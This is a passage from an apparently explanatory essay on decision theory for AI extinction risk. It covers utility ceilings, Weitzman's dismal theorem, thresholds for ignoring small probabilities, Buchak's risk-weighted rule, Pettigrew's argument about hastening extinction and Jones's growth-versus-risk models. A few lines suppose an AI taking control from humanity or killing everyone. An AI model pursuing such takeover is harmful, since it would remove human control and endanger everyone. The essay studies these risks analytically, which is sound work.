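| 100 billion | 0.99995 | 0.05 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10³² | 1 | 0.05 | 10⁻²⁰ |

A 5% risk still matters greatly, because its loss of 0.05 equals the value of about 510 million lives, counting up from zero. A million lives, counted the same way, are worth 0.0001, which is 10¹⁶ times the value of the 10⁻²⁰ cut.

The ceiling also rules out giving up a certain future of 10³² lives for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁵³ lives, because the certain future scores 1 and the gamble scores 10⁻²⁰.

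These results depend on N, which the theory doesn't specify. If N is 10³² instead, a million lives are worth 10⁻²⁶ and the 10⁻²⁰ cut is worth about 6 × 10⁻²¹, more than 600,000 times as much. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that a very high ceiling still allows choices that most people would call fanatical.

Continuity also supports a ceiling on utility if lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. Without a ceiling, a lottery could offer prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so any chance of playing it, however small, is better than any ordinary good outcome, which violates continuity. Someone who rejects minus infinity because it violates continuity therefore has the same reason to reject unbounded utility.

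### What the ceiling costs

Capping value makes a government unwilling to take small risks for much larger gains. If the cap is 1 and saving 100 billion lives scores 0.99995, the government would rather save them for certain than take a 99.99% chance of saving any larger number, even 10³², because that gamble scores at most 0.9999.

The ceiling causes a more practical problem if humanity's future is likely to be huge. Suppose survival leads to 10³² lives under each policy in the three-policy example. Survival then scores 1 with or without AI, so the policies score 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95, their probabilities of survival. If AI could save hundreds of millions of people over the next decade, those lives would add almost nothing to a total already at the ceiling. They would count mainly in the cases where humanity died out soon afterwards. Capping value would therefore rank the policies almost exactly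 as lexical priority does, even though it is meant to avoid extreme conclusions. The government could score near-term benefits on a separate scale, but it would need to explain why a life saved this decade counts separately from one in the distant future.

Lives that nobody can affect can also change the choice, as in the example of ancient Egypt. With this formula, a fixed number of people in a distant galaxy does not change the ranking of policies, because it shrinks all the gaps between them by the same fraction. The ranking can change if the number of distant people is correlated with a policy's success. Suppose there is a 90% chance that civilisations survive easily and 100 billion happy people already live in distant galaxies, and a 10% chance that civilisations rarely survive and those galaxies are empty. One policy creates a trillion lives, but only if civilisations survive easily.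 Another creates ten million lives, but only if they rarely survive. The first policy adds only about 0.00004 to expected utility, because total utility is already near the ceiling in the case where that policy succeeds. The second adds about 0.0001, so it ranks higher, even though it offers a 10% chance of ten million lives and the first offers a 90% chance of a trillion. Kosonen describes a similar case in which the choice depends on how good humanity's past was.

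Many utilitarians rely on the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. Kosonen's main result about ceilings is that someone who adds up everyone's welfare and then applies a bounded utility function to the total will sometimes violate this principle.

Suppose a coin toss will give Alice 10,000 extra good days if it lands heads and take away one if it lands tails. Whether or not she accepts the bet, distant galaxies contain 100 billion happy people if the coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails. On heads, the total is so close to the ceiling that each of Alice's extra days counts for about 1/22,000 as much as the day she would lose on tails. All 10,000 together count for less than half of that day, so refusing the bet ranks higher under the rule, even though refusing is worse for Alice and better for no one. Kosonen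 argues more generally that such conflicts arise whatever people's own attitudes to risk, provided that social utility has both a ceiling and a floor.

These cases depend on an unusual connection between a policy and distant events, so they count more against the ceiling as a theory of value than as a working rule for governments. A more familiar worry about a floor is that making a catastrophe vastly larger hardly matters if it is already close to the floor. In Kosonen's example, a coin toss leads to many miserable lives on heads or one lollipop on tails. If utility has a floor, it can be better to accept far more miserable lives on heads in return for a second lollipop on tails. A government using such a scale might see little difference between a permanent tyranny over a hundred billion people and one over a trillion.

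### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Without a floor on utility, expected losses can be infinite even if every possible outcome has finite utility. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Economists often measure the utility of consumption, C, with the function

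U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ, the curvature, says how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 2, utility is −1/C. Each tenfold fall in consumption then makes the outcome ten times worse, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

The expected loss stays finite only if the probabilities of larger disasters fall faster than the losses grow. If the probability of k successive tenfold falls in consumption is proportional to 1/k⁴, going from ten falls to eleven lowers the probability by about a third but multiplies the loss by ten, so the expected loss is infinite. A distribution like this has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

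Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid. Even if consumption growth follows a bell curve, people have to estimate the curve's spread from limited observations, and disasters are too rare for them to learn much about the extremes. Allowing for this uncertainty makes the tail fat, however many observations they have. He stated the theorem in terms of how much consumption people would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. Without a floor, this amount is infinite. If γ is above 1, expected utility is minus infinity for the same reason.

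His example was global warming. He drew on 22 studies cited in a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, allowed for gases escaping from thawing soils, and estimated the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures extremely crude, but thought that such uncertainty made the danger harder to dismiss.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman added a level of consumption, D, at which people die, and gave death a utility of 0. If γ is 2, utility above that level becomes 1/D − 1/C. He chose D using a number, λ, that measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of catastrophe:

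D = 1 / (1 + λ)

With present consumption set at 1, present utility is then λ. Studies of how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a λ of about 100. Weitzman thought the figure for civilisation as a whole would be much higher, and also tried 1,000. A 1% chance of total catastrophe has an expected utility loss of 1 if λ is 100 and 10 if λ is 1,000, so the floor removes the infinity, but the answer still depends on λ.

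William Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. The floor supports his point, because it keeps expected loss finite however fat the tail is. Weitzman had already argued that this replaces the infinity with a very large number that depends on poorly understood assumptions. Weitzman (2011) added that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular model.

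A floor on consumption is easy to justify for human extinction, since consumption can't fall further once everyone is dead. The theorem therefore gives no good reason to treat extinction as infinitely bad. But choosing λ amounts to deciding how bad extinction is, which the theorem doesn't determine.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should count very improbable cases as nothing. He wanted to explain why nobody would pay much to play a coin-tossing game whose expected prize was infinite. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended the same rule more recently, while Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to. Kosonen reports three proposed thresholds:

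| Author | Threshold | Basis | A 1% risk as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | 100 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The gap between the daily death risks of men aged 47 and 37 | About 1,450 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | 20 trillion |

All three thresholds would let the government ignore a 10⁻²⁰ cut in extinction risk. But a threshold doesn't affect probabilities above it, so if utility is unbounded, a chance just above Monton's threshold can still outweigh any guaranteed benefit. For example, with 10³² lives at stake, a 10⁻¹⁴ cut in extinction risk is worth 10¹⁸ expected lives. Buffon's threshold would exclude that cut, but it would also exclude many risks that sensible people insure against.

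Like Lee-Stronach's method, a threshold gives different results depending on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, the chance on any particular day is less than 3 in a million. That is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, so a government that counted each day separately could ignore the whole 10%.

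Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair called tail discounting, which lists outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, up to the threshold probability. Splitting extinction into days then makes no difference, because the days stay next to each other at the same end of the list. Oddly, though, whether extinction counts can depend on the chance of something worse. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and extinction has a one-in-a-million chance. If nothing worse could happen, extinction falls in the tail and the government ignores it. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a future full of suffering that is worse than extinction, the suffering fills the tail and extinction counts in full. Kosonen uses this point to argue that tail discounting would not dismiss extinction even if its probability were tiny.

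### Free safety measures and cheap ones

Ignoring small probabilities can lead someone to choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose two AI systems bring the same benefits, but one is safe and the other has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone. Under Buffon's threshold, the two rank equally, so someone could choose the dangerous one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude such possibilities no longer distinguish a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a far worse one with the same probability.

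Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, proposes using ordinary expected utility to break ties. The government would then choose the safe system. The tie-break also guarantees that Smith's own method, which ignores abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones, never selects an option that another dominates. But it helps only if the options are otherwise exactly equal. If making the dangerous system safe cost one dollar, a government using Buffon's threshold would not spend it, even though a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction amounts to 400,000 expected deaths with eight billion people alive.

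Critics object that Smith's method could also let people ignore very severe risks. He accepts this, and gives a case where he thinks ignoring such a risk is right. Someone is choosing between two grocery shops, and the route to one passes some diplomatic buildings. Driving that way slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, which could disrupt urgent negotiations and start a nuclear war. Nuclear war would be so bad that this tiny difference in risk could outweigh prices and distance, yet it seems absurd to choose a shop on that basis.

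The method is stricter for risks that someone could investigate. Smith considers whether a buyer may ignore the possibility that building materials give off high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. Knowing that levels are low on average isn't enough, because a bad batch would need no special explanation. If the batch had passed thorough tests, a high level would need a special explanation, and the buyer might be entitled to ignore that possibility. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe just because most of its systems had been harmless. It would need tests so thorough that, if a system passed them and then caused a catastrophe, the catastrophe would need a special explanation.

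### Small risks that add up

Small chances of preventing a disaster can add up, just as individually acceptable risks of 0.1% did over a hundred releases, so ignoring each one can lead to disaster. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance. Together they have a 99.3% chance of success. But an operator who applies Buffon's threshold ignores the chance that their own system will work, and so won't accept even a small downside to firing it. If every operator does this, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth.

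The operators could count their combined chance of success instead. Each operator's duty would then depend on how many other systems exist, even distant ones the operator can't influence. A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Kosonen's argument, asked why someone who cares only about people's welfare should consider this combined probability when their own choice changes only their part of it. The commenter thought that answering this would require reasons other than welfare. Expected utility avoids the problem because it gives each small contribution proportional weight.

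Ignoring small probabilities can also make a plan inconsistent over time. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that would bring a 1% chance of extinction. The overall risk is 1 in 100,000, so a government using Buffon's threshold would not pay for a cheap safeguard today. If it later found the flaw, the risk would be 1% and it would pay a great deal for the same safeguard. The government can predict this in advance and still refuse to pay now. Kosonen shows that people who ignore small probabilities violate independence in this way, and that a trader could exploit them.

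Changing the method for ignoring small probabilities doesn't seem to help. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method, including tail discounting, leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context fails for the same reason.

### Why AI risk passes the thresholds

Many published estimates of the risk from AI are far above every proposed threshold. Kosonen cites Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and a 2018 survey in which the median expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5%. Even an estimate of 0.1%, which she treats as very conservative, is ten times Buffon's threshold. In the three-policy example, waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points compared with building now, and this difference is also above every threshold. Someone who thinks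 AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone can't use any of these thresholds to dismiss the danger.

A single donor's effect is much smaller. Using the 0.1% figure, and assuming that $1 billion spent on AI safety would remove a hundredth of the risk, Kosonen calculates that the money would cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's. A $10,000 donation would cut the chance by 1 in 10 billion, which is above only Monton's threshold. If the risk is 5% instead, the $1 billion would cut it by 1 in 2,000, which is above all three thresholds. The one-hundredth figure is a guess, and the results change in proportion to it.

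Someone who ignores improbable futures, such as the settlement of other galaxies, may still have a strong reason to reduce AI risk. Kosonen compares the $10,000 donation with buying mosquito nets, which would save about 2.5 lives. The AI donation does better if the expected number of future lives is above 25 billion. With a population of 11 billion and lifespans of 80 years, humanity would have to last another 265 years on average, which is consistent even with a one-in-six chance of extinction this century.

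Ignoring very small probabilities, like the fanaticism objection, doesn't address cases where the stakes are enormous but the probability is ordinary. If someone assigns a 1% chance to a future of 10³² lives, no proposed threshold excludes that chance, and it still outweighs all the benefits of having AI sooner.

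## Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

A government that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can be more cautious than expected utility requires, even if it treats extinction as finitely bad and takes every probability into account. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, enough extra weight on it favours waiting over building AI now. But some possible futures are worse than extinction, and giving them extra weight can count against keeping humanity alive.

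### Buchak's rule

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Lara Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would value the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory explains both choices by assuming that the second $50 is worth less to them than the first. That is true of Alice but not of Bob, who dislikes the gamble as a whole.

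To represent Bob, Buchak first rewrites expected utility. A gamble with two outcomes guarantees at least the worse one and adds a chance, p, of gaining the difference:

EU = u(worse) + p[u(better) − u(worse)]

Her own rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), replaces p with r(p):

REU = u(worse) + r(p)[u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r rises from 0 to 1 as p does, and its shape represents a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%, so Bob values the coin toss at $25 and takes the $50. When there are more than two outcomes, the rule starts with the utility of the worst one. For each better outcome in turn, it adds the increase in utility over the outcome just below, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well.

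Buchak's rule also fits a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Maximizing expected utility can't produce both preferences, whatever utilities the outcomes have. Buchak's rule produces both if, for example, nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has a utility of 2, and r(p) = p². The 10% chance of $5 million then scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012, while the certain $1 million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99.

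Thoma and Weisberg (2019) object in *No escape from Allais* that the rule applies only to "grand world" decisions, whose outcomes include everything a person cares about, and that it has difficulty accommodating Allais's pattern there. Someone who wins $1 million still faces all of life's other risks, so no option is certain. Defenders of expected utility explain the pattern differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply getting nothing, because it brings regret. If they are right, Allais's pattern is not evidence against expected utility.

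### How much caution it takes to prefer waiting

The table applies Buchak's rule to the three-policy example, with extinction at 0.

| Policy | Chance of survival | Utility if humanity survives | Expected utility | REU with p² | REU with p³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 94% | 110 | 103.4 | 97.2 | 91.4 |
| Wait | 96% | 105 | 100.8 | 96.8 | 92.9 |
| Never build | 95% | 100 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |

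Building now is still better with p², but waiting is better with p³. The ranking changes at an exponent of about 2.2. Someone with that exponent would value an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $22, which is cautious but not bizarre.

Raising the exponent affects the choice much as raising the extinction risk does. With p², the 6% risk gets a weight of 11.6% and the 4% risk gets 7.8%, so each counts for nearly twice its probability. With p³, small risks count for nearly three times their probability. A government that uses p² will prefer waiting if it values extinction below about −11, compared with −130 under expected utility. The loss from extinction then needs to be only 11 times the gain from having AI soon, instead of 23 times.

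Risk weighting of this kind doesn't make extinction infinitely bad and is compatible with continuity. In the first section, survival worth 105 was exactly as good as a gamble with a 4.5% risk of extinction and survival worth 110 otherwise. With p², the two are equally good when the risk is 2.3%. But risk weighting doesn't answer the fanaticism objection. If survival is already likely, p² nearly doubles the value of cutting extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰, so a government with unbounded utility would be even more willing to pay for the cut.

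### Maximin

The most cautious rule is maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. In Buchak's formula, this means r(p) is 0 for every p below 1, so a better outcome adds nothing to a policy's score unless it is certain. Each of the three policies can end in extinction, so all of them score 0 and maximin ranks them equally. Like infinite disvalue, it gives no weight to cutting the risk from 6% to 4%. But if one policy carried no risk of extinction, maximin would rank it first, even if it left humanity barely better off than extinct.

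*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) shows how to break such ties by letting r rise to infinity as p approaches 1, for example with r(p) = −log(1 − p). The worst outcome still has absolute priority, but when two options have the same worst outcome, their other outcomes determine which ranks higher. With this function and natural logarithms, waiting scores 338, building now 309 and never building 300. Benefits still matter, since building now would score highest if survival with early AI were worth more than about 120.

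Easwaran distinguishes this rule from leximin, which always puts avoiding the worst outcomes first. In the three-policy example, leximin picks the policy with the lowest extinction risk, as lexical priority does.

### Futures worse than extinction

We have assumed so far that extinction is the worst outcome. But humanity might survive under a permanent tyranny in which most lives contain more suffering than happiness. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that this possibility creates a problem for longtermists, who think the most urgent priority is to give humanity a long and good future. If they are risk-averse, their own values may imply that humanity should die out sooner.

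A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected utility of survival is 40. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −100 + 98 = −2

Certain extinction therefore ranks above survival. For survival to rank higher, the chance of a good future would have to exceed about 71%, compared with 50% under expected utility. Under maximin, any chance of the miserable future, even one in a trillion, would make certain extinction the best option.

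Pettigrew's model has four futures, which he values by adding up happiness and subtracting suffering. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The table also shows the weight each future gets if r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight with p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years of very happy lives | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| A mediocre or shorter happy future | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
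| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or to one that peacefully and painlessly raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes change in proportion. Under expected utility theory, the donor should help prevent extinction, because doing so adds about a billion units of expected utility. With an exponent of 1.5, the donor should help hasten extinction, because the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the very happy one.

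An exponent of 1.5 represents fairly ordinary caution. Someone with this exponent would prefer a birdwatching trip with 36 new species for certain to one with an even chance of 100 or none. Pettigrew finds that his result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, and also if art, science and other achievements make the happy future up to about 2.5 times as good, or about 8 times with an exponent of 1.6. But if donations also modestly improve the quality of the future, preventing extinction becomes better again with an exponent of 1.5, though greater caution can restore Pettigrew's result.

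The result also depends on the very happy future being unlikely. Suppose it had a 10% chance and the miserable future a 0.1% chance. The happy future would still be 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but with an exponent of 1.5 it would now get about 21 times as much weight. The donor should then help prevent extinction. Most people who think AI could bring lasting prosperity would put the chance of a very good future well above 1 in 100,000.

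### Pettigrew's premises

Pettigrew's argument about risk-averse people has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some attitudes of the person choosing and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is Buchak's.
3. When people apply it to moral choices, they should use their own probabilities and attitudes to risk, but measure outcomes by how morally good they are.
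4. On present evidence, hastening extinction then has the highest risk-weighted value for anyone who is moderately risk-averse.

A stronger version applies to everyone, including people who are comfortable with risk. It replaces the personal attitude in premise 3 with the combined attitudes of everyone the choice affects, giving extra weight to the most cautious. In Pettigrew's example, eight climbers are roped together, and the leader has to decide, without consulting them, whether to continue. All eight value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three are cautious enough to want to descend. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend. He adds that most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, so anyone who chooses on their behalf should also be risk-averse.

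He doesn't recommend acting on the conclusion and says he doesn't know what to make of the argument. Many readers will think it counts against the values or the decision theory it starts from.

### The reply in The Monist

*The Monist* published Pettigrew's article in 2024 alongside a reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, in which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) make three objections. They first question why anyone should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. These attitudes may be only personal judgements about how to pursue goals, in which case they don't show what is good for people. If they do show what is good for people, they conflict with impartiality.

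In the example, two people, Ann and Bob, both have Allais's preferences. The first policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. The second gives Ann a 1% chance of a large benefit, a 98% chance of a small one and a 1% chance of nothing, and gives Bob a 2% chance of a small benefit. Both prefer the first policy. But the chances are linked so that, under either policy, there is a 1% chance that one person gets a large benefit and the other a small one, and a 99% chance that one gets a small benefit and the other nothing. An impartial policymaker, who doesn't care which of them gets which benefit, should think the policies equally good.

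Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, so this objection is weaker against a government that follows its own citizens' attitudes. But Pettigrew's stronger argument relies mainly on future generations, who haven't elected anyone.

They also explain the climbing case differently, saying that the leader should descend because people shouldn't expose others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This principle explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. It would also count heavily against hastening extinction, which hardly anyone has agreed to.

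The second objection is that a choice can affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a woman could have a child in her twenties. The child would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. If the woman waited until her thirties, she would have a different child, who would grow up to love risk but be certain to have a satisfactory life. Whichever child she has, the rule implies that she should have made the other choice, because the first child's caution favours waiting and the second child's love of risk favours the gamble.

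AI policy could create the same problem on a large scale, since it would affect where people live, whom they meet and how they bring up their children. Mogensen also argues, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

The third objection applies even to someone who accepts Buchak's rule and is very risk-averse. Extinction would prevent a miserable future, but people can also work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace some chance of a miserable future with the same chance of a good future than with the same chance of extinction.

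No one has a peaceful way to end humanity either. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that people want children, so voluntary extinction is very unlikely. Violent or reckless methods would probably also make a miserable future more likely. Wars cause suffering and damage cooperation, and an AI that failed to kill everyone might still take control from humanity. Of their objections, this one matters most for policy because it doesn't depend on which decision theory is correct.

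### Choices made in stages

The most common objection to rules like Buchak's is that they can lead people to make a plan and then abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a powerful AI system is possible, and will find out next year. If the system is possible, the government can build it, with a 96% chance of survival worth 110 and a 4% chance of extinction, or choose not to, in which case survival is certain and worth 100. If the system isn't possible, survival is also certain and worth 100.

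| | Refrain | Build if possible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility before learning | 100 | 102.8 |
| Expected utility after learning that AI is possible | 100 | 105.6 |
| REU with p² before learning | 100 | 98.3 |
| REU with p² after learning that AI is possible | 100 | 101.4 |

With p², the government plans not to build the system but builds it once it learns that it can. The news doubles both the chance of extinction, from 2% to 4%, and the chance of gaining the extra 10 points, from 48% to 96%. But the weight on the gain quadruples, from 23% to 92%, while the weight on extinction only about doubles. Expected utility favours building both before and after the news.

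The damage depends on how the government handles later choices. The lecture notes *Risk* explain that a myopic decision-maker treats each choice as if it were the only one, whereas a sophisticated one considers what it will probably do later. A sophisticated government would foresee that it was going to build the system and would give up as much as 1.7 points now to make that impossible. It would also rather not find out whether AI is possible, even if the information were free. A resolute government would keep to its original plan without giving up any points. But keeping to a plan is harder for a government than for a person, because voters can replace the people who made it.

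Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Anyone persuaded by Pettigrew's earlier position can therefore reject the second premise of his argument about extinction. Briggs added that people who follow Buchak's rule lose a useful way of simplifying decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects their arguments and maintains that people who follow her rule are rational. She has also defended avoiding free information, on the ground that it might be misleading.

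Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a case where that defence doesn't help. There is a 70% chance that two planets both have a good future, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that both have a miserable one, worth −100 each. With p², the gamble is unacceptable on either planet. Humanity can end life on its own planet now, or wait for a technology that would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. The technology has a 50% chance of being feasible. Waiting scores −15.5 and acting now scores −2, even though waiting only adds a chance to prevent a second unacceptable gamble and doesn't expose anyone to misleading information.

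This matters for AI because much of the case for waiting is that people will know more later and have better options. Under expected utility, free information or an extra option is never a disadvantage in cases like these, but under risk weighting it sometimes is. A government that wants to delay AI to learn more would therefore need to check that its decision rule assigns positive value to the information it expects to gain.

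### Comparing extinction with tyranny

If a cautious government counts outcomes worse than extinction, it can't choose an AI policy by extinction risk alone. Suppose extinction is still worth 0, permanent tyranny is worth −100, and survival without tyranny has its usual value. Building now carries a 6% risk of extinction and a 1% risk of tyranny. Waiting cuts the extinction risk to 4%, but it might raise the risk of tyranny to 2% if many countries have to enforce the delay with surveillance.

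| Policy | Extinction risk | Tyranny risk | Expected utility | REU with p³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6% | 1% | 101.3 | 85.5 |
| Wait, no extra tyranny risk | 4% | 1% | 98.8 | 87.1 |
| Wait, extra tyranny risk | 4% | 2% | 96.7 | 81.3 |

With p³, waiting is better if it leaves the risk of tyranny unchanged, but if it raises that risk by even one percentage point, building now is better. If building now were more likely to lead to tyranny, perhaps because one company or state would gain control of everyone else, the same weighting would strengthen the case for waiting.

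Even a risk-averse person who ranks certain extinction above survival usually wouldn't favour a slightly higher chance of extinction. In the earlier example with a 70% chance of a good future, survival scored −2 with p². Suppose a policy adds a 5% chance of extinction and reduces the chances of the good and miserable futures in proportion, to 66.5% and 28.5%. The score falls to −4.7, because the good future loses more weight than the miserable one. The chance of extinction would have to exceed about 97% for the score to rise above −2 again. With these numbers, certain extinction ranks above certain survival, but small cuts in extinction risk still improve the score when that risk is already low.

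Some measures are worthwhile for a government at any level of risk aversion. Suppose independent inspections of AI companies would cut the chance of an AI takeover that killed everyone and make it harder for one company to seize power. If the inspections cost nothing, they would be worthwhile under every version of Buchak's rule, because r always rises with p. If they were expensive, the government would need to decide how much prosperity to give up for safety, and r would affect the answer.

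## Trading economic growth against extinction

Economists who study this choice put prosperity and survival into one utility function, which lets them calculate how much extinction risk a given rise in living standards would justify. The usual starting point is Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones uses simple models to find which assumptions change the answer, without trying to settle whether anyone should build advanced AI. He calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up."

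### The value of a year of life

In Jones's models, a year of life with consumption c has the utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

This is the function Weitzman used, plus a constant ū. Death has a utility of 0. Without the constant, if γ were above 1, everyone would have negative utility and so be better off dead. Extinction carries no penalty beyond the lost utility of the people who would have lived.

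Jones sets ū using a standard estimate of how Americans value their own safety. A 40-year-old with 40 years left values their life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, ū is 6 for log utility (γ = 1), 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility. With γ = 2, a year of life has a utility of 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. Log utility has no upper limit, and reaches 7 when consumption is 2.7 times today's level and 10 when it is 55 times today's level.

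### How long to run the AI

In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

One more year of use gains a fraction g of annual consumption. It also puts at risk, with probability δ, lives worth v(c) times annual consumption per year, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)). Both sides scale with the number of people and the length of the future, so these cancel. Society should therefore run the AI until

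v(c) = g / δ

Today v(c) is 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have better lives to lose. If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should stop using it when v(c) reaches 10.

| γ | v(c) | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
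| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three values γ has. Experts disagree about the risk by much more than this factor of two.

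The rule also implies different choices for rich and poor people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would start the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption and would refuse even at 1%.

### A single decision to build

Jones's second model is closer to the choice between building AI and never building it. If society builds AI, there is some probability that everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, consumption grows faster forever. If society doesn't build it, consumption grows by 2% a year with no risk of extinction. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which building is still worthwhile.

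Future years count for less in this model because of discounting and deaths, partly offset by births. In the baseline, these add up to an effective discount rate of 2% a year, half of which comes from a mortality rate of 1%. With γ = 2, total welfare per person alive today is then

No AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

AI with 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

AI with infinite consumption: 7/0.02 = 350

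The cutoff for 10% growth is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%. The increase is small partly because the ceiling is low. A rise from 6 to 7 would justify at most a 1 in 7 risk, and ordinary growth halves that figure because people would get much of the way to the ceiling without AI.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
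|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, the fanatical result mentioned earlier. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. A γ above 1 puts a ceiling on utility, but that doesn't guarantee caution. With γ = 1.01, the ceiling is about 106 and a year of life today scores only 6, so the cutoff for acceptable risk is still 93%. With γ = 2, the result is cautious because life today is assumed to be already six-sevenths as good as consumption could ever make it.

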